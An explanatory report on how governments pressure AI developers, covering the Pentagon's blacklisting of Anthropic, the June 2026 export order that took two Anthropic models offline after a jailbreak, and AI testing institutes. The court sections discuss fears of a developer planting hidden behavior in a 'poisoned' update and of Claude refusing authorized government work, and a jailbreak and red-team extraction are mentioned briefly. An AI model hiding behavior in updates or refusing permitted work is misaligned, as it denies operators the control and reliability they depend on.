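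SpaceX depends less on public money than it used to, because four-fifths of its revenue comes from elsewhere. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that this gives it more leverage than a traditional defense contractor has. He says SpaceX has the government "over the barrel". That goes too far if he means that Washington could not force the company to keep working. Officials could take over the satellites and order the staff to operate them, and most would probably comply.

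Punishing SpaceX would be much harder. Revoking its launch licenses would leave the Pentagon's satellites on the ground. If a government takeover drove away the engineers, it would secure Starlink only temporarily, since the satellites last about five years and someone has to build and launch their replacements. So the United States can probably compel SpaceX to serve it, but it cannot yet do without the company. Ukraine and other foreign customers have no such legal power over SpaceX and can only ask Washington to intervene.

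### How much of this applies to AI models

Governments can replace an AI model much faster than a rocket. Several developers sell models of similar ability that customers connect to in similar ways. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, it could turn to other developers to replace Claude in its military systems, whereas the Space Force could find nobody to take its three satellite missions. A developer can also give a government a copy of its model to run on the government's own computers, which is not possible with a satellite network.

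An AI developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict it, charge more for it or switch it off remotely, much as SpaceX can with its terminals. It can also forbid uses such as weapons in its terms of service. If the model suddenly performs worse, a foreign customer may be unable to tell whether the cause is a fault, a company decision or an order from the developer's home state. Ukraine has faced the same uncertainty with Starshield since October.

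Computing power is harder to replace than an AI model, which makes it more like rockets. Data centers need chips, land and electricity, and new ones can take years to build. A government might switch from one developer's model to another's within months, but if both models run in the same company's data centers, it would still depend on that company.

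## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use

The Space Force could not find a replacement for SpaceX, but when the Pentagon set out to replace Anthropic in 2026, it took about seven months. The dispute began over two restrictions that Anthropic placed on military use of its Claude models. It is unusually well documented for a dispute between a frontier AI developer and its home state, because both sides had to submit emails and memos to the courts.

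### From contract to blacklist

The most detailed account, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes a good working relationship up to early 2026. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, under looser terms than the public gets. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won similar contracts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026).

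Anthropic's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also wrote that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from the emails that the dispute was about the two bans, not access to the model.

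On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which bars a supplier's products from specified government work on security grounds, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Using the Act would imply that the military could not do without Claude, which conflicted with treating it as too dangerous to use.

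Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The United States began bombing Iran the following day.

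Hegseth signed the formal papers on March 3, and the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude. Yet on March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and said they were "very close".

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. The older, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, is a defense statute that Congress passed because it worried that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The newer, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its wider definition covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate its design.

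Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement but instead chose a law that agencies rarely use.

Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hears challenges under the 2018 act, while a challenge under the defense statute starts in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic filed both kinds of challenge on March 9. Its trial court case, in San Francisco, also attacked Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Michael accused the company of choosing San Francisco to get a friendly court and called the D.C. Circuit case more important.

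| | Defense statute (§ 3252) | 2018 act (§ 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Judge suspended the designation, March 26 | Court left the designation in force, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25 |

The two designations rest on different statutory powers, as Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief, so striking down one leaves the other in force. In the April order, reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI in wartime. From then on, the Pentagon had a legal basis for excluding Claude, whatever the courts in San Francisco decided.

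### The California ruling

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment. Much of her evidence came from the officials themselves. In his announcement, Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and its rhetoric. The only rationale on file was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on March 2, after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had considered the company a supply-chain risk before the negotiations became public. She also thought Michael's friendly email of March 4 made no sense if he believed he was dealing with a saboteur.

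The memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a battle. Anthropic answered that it cannot see what the military asks Claude, and that it cannot alter a model or shut it off once it is running on Pentagon systems. The government did not rebut this. Anthropic can only supply a new version, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use.

The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was that it didn't trust the company. In the order, Judge Lin also faults the procedure. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

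Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of five agencies that had taken only interim steps against the company. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Trump appointed both. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Katsas found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary.

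Katsas's reasoning starts with the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court noted these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way abroad. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes Katsas's worry that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail.

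On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions on AI regulation. The majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance the risks of the technology.

The majority's fear has some basis, because a developer decides in training what its model will refuse, and tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. But the known refusals are weak evidence of sabotage. The refusal the government cited repeatedly in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that anyone there suspected malice. The fear also applies to every developer, since any could put hidden behavior into an update. The Pentagon could guard against a bad update by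 keeping the version it already tested, although that version would soon be out of date.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, an appointee of the first President Bush, dissented over the meaning of "supply chain risk". She evidently thought that Anthropic did not meet the definition. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* omits the "not" and so gives her the majority's view. At the hearing in May she sharply criticized Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Katsas said at the same hearing that the government might worry about an unpredictable model even if it did not suspect the model's maker.

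If unpredictability and an open dispute over terms are enough to justify a designation, the secretary could designate almost any other AI supplier that turns him down. Anthropic made this argument on October 13, when it asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the petition as saying that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.

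By November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Samuel Morse predicted that day that it probably would. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026), he cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing might not change the result. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work.

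### How hard Claude was to replace

Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military sort and analyze intelligence. eWeek reports that special forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Maven still included Claude during the war with Iran. Michael later said that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which he called a mistake regardless of the dispute.

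Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The Pentagon took longer because its contractors had built the model into larger systems. In June it was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified work, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Claude, including everything on Maven.

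The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. A Korean summary of that report, 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), says that the Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained the model. The delay was still short for a wartime military that had relied on one supplier.

It is harder to establish whether the replacements are as good as Claude. Michael, who had a strong incentive to praise them, told reporters that troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the official blamed the government's setup, which did not allow AI agents or access to email, rather than the available models.

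The replacement developers probably accepted the terms that Anthropic refused. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break, reportedly with a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. If he was right, the Pentagon got what it wanted, but his judgment isn't conclusive because he was writing about a rival that had just taken his customer. If the layer does restrict the military, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something it had denied Anthropic.

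Parts of the government still used Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, and offered it to selected organizations to help them defend their software. News reports cited in Judge Lin's order indicate that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, soon began deploying it. The White House budget office prepared rules to let other agencies do the same, and Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together.

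So the government could replace Claude where rival models were good enough, and it went back to Anthropic when it particularly wanted something the company had. Even after they resumed cooperating, the government used export law in June to force two of Anthropic's newest models offline.

### What Anthropic lost and gained

The contract was a small loss. It was worth at most $100 million a year, far less than Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX for computing power. The larger danger was that contractors and other businesses would leave too. Anthropic told the California court that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. By September it said the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters.

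These are the company's own figures, and a large loss helps its case. The losses described in the California ruling are much smaller. One partner with a multimillion-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers wrote with worried questions. In May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and government lawyers cited the rising valuation as a sign that the company had not suffered. Lin replied that her March injunction had been protecting the company.

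That protection is incomplete now that the other designation has survived. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely. The designation covers only defense work, but a contractor may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether than to prove it never used Claude on a military project. A designation can therefore make a supplier lose business that the government has no legal power to prohibit.

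The D.C. Circuit's docket lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. It lists only one outside brief supporting the Pentagon. Many of these supporters of the company may care more about limiting the government's power to punish companies than about Anthropic's rules for weapons. Anthropic's valuation doesn't show that refusing the Pentagon won it customers, because investors had many other reasons to buy its shares.

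### Whether a supplier may limit an army

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and said that the president and the American people, not unelected executives, should decide what the armed forces do. As an example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders proposed that officials call the company for permission, in real time, if they needed an exception to one of its bans. A commander under attack could hardly wait for an answer. Voters also cannot remove the people who run Anthropic, as they could a president who misused AI.

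Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed the brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a narrower version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects when a supplier of critical AI sells to the military and then keeps control over lawful uses, because this makes operations uncertain.

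In reply, Popular AI (2026) argues in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that a customer can reject a supplier's terms and a supplier can refuse a customer's demands, but a government may not use its other powers to punish the refusal. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also doubted that requiring uses to be "lawful" was a sufficient safeguard. Anthropic's example was the bulk processing of Americans' location and browsing data, which companies sell.

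Most of both arguments can be true at once. An army has good reason not to rely on a model whose maker may object to how it is used. That justifies buying a different model, but it does not justify telling contractors to stop using Claude for work unrelated to the military. However, if only one supplier had a capable model, its refusal to sell would decide what the army can do, whatever the supplier intended. The Pentagon had come closer to that situation than it needed to by relying on one model.

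### Who gave way

In the reading that favors the state, Anthropic defied the government and lost its federal customers within a day. Its largest military customer replaced it in about seven months, during a war, and an appeals court approved. Every other developer could see the consequences of refusing. The Pentagon's fallback was poor in February, when Claude was the only model in its most important systems, but it improved as each system moved to another model. In the terms of the earlier bargaining example, the state improved its own fallback rather than only threatening to worsen the company's.

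In the reading that favors the company, Anthropic turned down its most powerful customer and kept both bans. It persuaded one court that the government had broken the law, raised money at a valuation far higher than any defense contract could explain, and was soon discussing its next model with the White House. The government imposed nearly every penalty it had threatened and still did not get Claude without restrictions.

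The readings differ partly because they concern different kinds of control. Anthropic kept control of the terms on which it sells Claude but did not gain control over how the American military uses AI. If it hoped to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, its refusal removed only its own model. The Pentagon could work around the refusal because three rivals had good enough models and were willing to sell them. That willingness could change, as the briefs from OpenAI and Google employees suggest. If all the leading developers insisted on the same two bans, the Pentagon would have to accept them, settle for weaker models or try to compel the developers. Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act in February but did not use it, so whether the Act can be used to force a developer to remove restrictions from a model remains untested.

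## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

The Pentagon's designation kept Claude out of defense work but left Anthropic free to sell it elsewhere. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further and barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models. Within five hours, no customer anywhere could use them. The ban lasted 18 days.

### How Anthropic chose its own customers

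Anthropic was the first to restrict this technology. Its Mythos Preview model, announced in April, could find unknown flaws in software and combine several of them into a working attack. The company judged it too dangerous for general sale and offered it only through a defensive program called Project Glasswing. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Glasswing began with 12 American technology and finance companies. Anthropic then added about 40 American software companies in consultation with US security agencies.

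Foreign governments and businesses also wanted to use Mythos to check their own software, and had to ask a private company for access. Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to The Washington Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Some outlets identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June.

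Anthropic was choosing the customers, but Washington already had some say over the foreign ones. The telecom firm case damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. The White House told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that it had first threatened export controls over that case. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the firm's access without any such threat. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Anthropic released its next models.

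### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and that nobody had objected.

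Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger cyberattacks pose to banks. Jassy told him about Fable but said he was worried about every developer's most advanced models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

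On Friday, June 12, officials tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, Anthropic needed a license before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, and violating it could bring criminal penalties.

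Anthropic switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans, but it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Its other models stayed available. Developers found that automated work had stopped partway through, and companies hurried to replace the models with rivals, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

By Axios's account, the 90 minutes' notice described in news reports was the time Anthropic had to withdraw the models itself, before any binding order. Axios reported that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat that it did not describe. That deadline would have passed at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter with the binding order came. Both Axios and Fortune got the 90-minute figure from a source close to the company,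 who may have been the same person. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, gives the time of the letter but mentions no deadline.

The two sides also disagree about whether the 1 p.m. call was the first warning. Anthropic's source said it was, but a senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Customers received no notice.

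### Recklessness or overreaction

A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" for the order, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration, wrote that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Much of the complaint was about the company's attitude. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as an isolated case.

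Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had got nothing out of Fable that weaker models could not provide. In tests described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. The researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If so, withdrawing Fable did not prevent attackers from getting the researchers' results with other models.

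The company ran these tests itself and badly needed that result, but it had some outside support. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the ban, which they said took the best tools away from defenders.

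Anthropic's reply, however, covers only the jailbreak that Amazon found. The company concedes that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks and that someone will probably find a much broader one eventually. Amazon's researchers found theirs in at most two days. An official could reasonably fear that others would find something worse, and that it would matter more with Fable because the underlying model was so capable. But that fear was just as reasonable before June 9, when the government was helping to test Fable's safeguards and, if Anthropic's account is right, explicitly approved the release.

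The administration may have had other motives. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon, but a White House official said the two disputes were unrelated.

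### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two powers described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under the act also lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security require a company to get a license for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods or technology will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The bureau does this in a confidential "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

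Under the same rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An export order could therefore apply to a foreign engineer in San Francisco.

One legal difficulty is that a person who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, while the weights, the numbers that make up the model, stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had treated remote use of software as outside its rules. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that legislators thought the bureau lacked the power to do so. Another difficulty is that the regulation concerns certain countries, whereas the letter covered every foreigner.

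The government's best answer is probably to point to distillation, in which a lab asks someone else's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. If enough answers can reveal how to build a similar model, access gives away some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules exempt finished software from the deemed-export provision even though a skilled engineer can work backward from the software to its source code.

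*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers, such as those that would help with a cyberattack, might be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was in dispute. He calls the legal framework plausible but objects that the letter applied no standard for when the government may switch off a model.

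On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government lifted it a week later. These legal doubts were little use to Anthropic while the order was in force, because a company facing criminal penalties has to obey first and argue afterward. Courts can move quickly, but perhaps not quickly enough. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic won its first court order 17 days after suing, almost as long as this entire ban lasted.

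### What Anthropic gave to end the ban

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but two days later the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no one knows how to build. Amodei took a hands-off role, which people familiar with the talks said reduced friction, and his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick.

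On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. The approved list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable stayed banned until June 30 and returned to customers worldwide on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also stops more harmless programming work. In addition, the company made four commitments to the government:

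- early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- prompt information about serious jailbreaks and misuse, along with advance copies of its reports on threats;
- dedicated staff and a significant allocation of computing power for joint research and government testing;
- work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

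These terms are mild. Anthropic says they partly continue nearly two years of cooperation, and the published version contains no penalty for breaking them and no government veto over releases. Officials who had reportedly demanded unbreakable safeguards settled for a fix to one known weakness. They had reasons to compromise. A long ban could have shaken confidence in American AI, and the ban also undercut President Trump's program to sell American AI systems to allies, as Axios noted in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

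But it is generous to call Anthropic's commitments "voluntary" when the company made them to get its best products back on the market. When Lutnick let Mythos 5 return, he wrote in his letter that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. The company had also filed to go public, and few investors would ignore the risk of another shutdown. The ban was short because the government chose to end it, so its length is good evidence that Anthropic could satisfy officials but hardly any evidence that it could have resisted them.

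Anthropic may also have given up less than it seems. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a fair and transparent process. It objected that the order had not followed such a process. A developer that opposed all government control would have given up much more by making the same commitments.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6

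OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when Commerce acted against Anthropic. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company called the step voluntary and said such a process should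 not become the long-term default. It scheduled the public release for July 9.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official denied the administration had then given OpenAI a "green light", saying no permission was necessary. That was probably legally correct. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, and one person familiar with that order had called it a "de-facto licensing regime". The government got a two-week restriction from OpenAI without issuing an order or citing a statute.

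Fear of the same treatment may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials since before Anthropic's shutdown, shared some of their concern about cyberattacks, and expected the delay to be brief. The case weakens the theory that the administration acted against Anthropic purely out of spite, because the administration also restricted a company it was on good terms with. But OpenAI received a request and had time to plan, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using.

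### The part Amazon played

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power and sold its models to cloud customers. It had a lot to lose from a ban, and there is no sign that Jassy asked for one. In The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026), the columnist Ross Douthat raises the possibility, without endorsing it, that companies may turn on their own partners to avoid becoming irrelevant if they expect one AI developer to take the whole market.

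Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had made its own assessment. The security agencies were already alarmed, so Jassy's call may have affected the timing more than the decision. But Commerce acted the day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and it is hard to believe the call made no difference. A competitor with worse intentions could also find a flaw in a rival's model and report it to officials who already distrust the rival. If nobody had agreed on how serious a flaw must be to justify an order, a minor one could be enough.

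Anthropic's proposed remedy for that is a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. This would make a malicious or exaggerated report easier to dismiss. But if the government adopted the scale, developers and their investors would have helped write the test for when the government should act against them. That is a route to regulatory capture, although it is hard to see who could write a sensible scale without the companies' expertise.

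### Customers outside the United States

Foreign customers had no say in the decision and could not appeal it to their own governments. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or testing the model when "a foreign government" switched it off. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release. In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy also quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who said that a nation that depends on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight".

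The partial approval of June 26 showed the difference in status. Lutnick's list contained American organizations, whose foreign employees could also use Mythos 5. On June 30, when customers everywhere were about to get Fable back, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos 5 for its international Glasswing partners.

The practical harm abroad was probably small. Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few organizations could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. An order covering every Anthropic model would be far worse if it came after hospitals or tax offices had spent years building on them. Switching to another American developer would offer little protection, because Commerce could send that company a letter too.

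Foreign customers can protect themselves by using models with downloadable weights, which they can run on their own computers and no government can switch off remotely. Many of the strongest such models are Chinese, and cybersecurity experts said in their open letter that these were only months behind the best American ones. The more often Washington uses its power over American models, the more reason foreign customers have to accept that gap. The European Commission had already proposed measures in early June to strengthen Europe's own chips, AI and cloud services, but replacing what Europe buys from American companies will take years.

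### Use of the power since June

It is not clear whether Commerce has used this power against another AI model since June. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic had to explain why its models had gone offline. A developer that received a letter before releasing a model could comply without anyone outside noticing.

The government has not given up this power. In his July testimony, Kessler warned that his bureau could restrict the models of developers that ignored the president's June 2 executive order, S&P Global reported. The order asks developers to voluntarily share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. After Kessler's warning, a developer that declines has to consider that its model could be restricted as Fable was.

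However, the June order restricted access by foreigners and left the models in Anthropic's possession, so the company's American employees could lawfully have gone on using them, including for research on the next model. An export ban can stop a developer from selling its best AI, but does little to control how the developer uses it internally.

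## Whether governments can check what the companies tell them

When Anthropic and US officials disagreed in June about how dangerous Fable 5 was, most of the public evidence came from tests Anthropic had run itself. To judge such claims, a government needs its own technical staff, computing power and access to models. Britain and the United States each have an office that tests frontier models. The American office is much smaller, but the US government also has the National Security Agency (NSA), whose codebreakers mattered more by the end of the year.

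### The British institute and the American center

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced what is now the AI Security Institute in November 2023. It has about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some of them do red-teaming, attacking a model to see whether its safeguards hold. In the spring of 2026, they took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. DSIT, the government department responsible for the institute, says it has tested more than 30.

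When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It published its findings six days later.

The American office tests models for risks to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It began under President Biden and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For most of 2026 it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though reporters often still use the old name.

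| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | about $80 million | $10 million, plus a temporary loan |
| Staff | about 100 | a "tiny" division, in the Associated Press's words |
| Top pay below senior leaders | about $195,000 | just under $200,000 for most federal staff |
| Access to models | by consent | by consent |
| Own power to block a release | none | none |
| Findings | publishes some | stopped publishing in 2026 |

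The British budget in the table is calculated from an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Members of Congress note in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that CAISI's $10 million came out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes a loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that even a limited version of the center would need $26 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman whose bill would write CAISI into law, thinks the center needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

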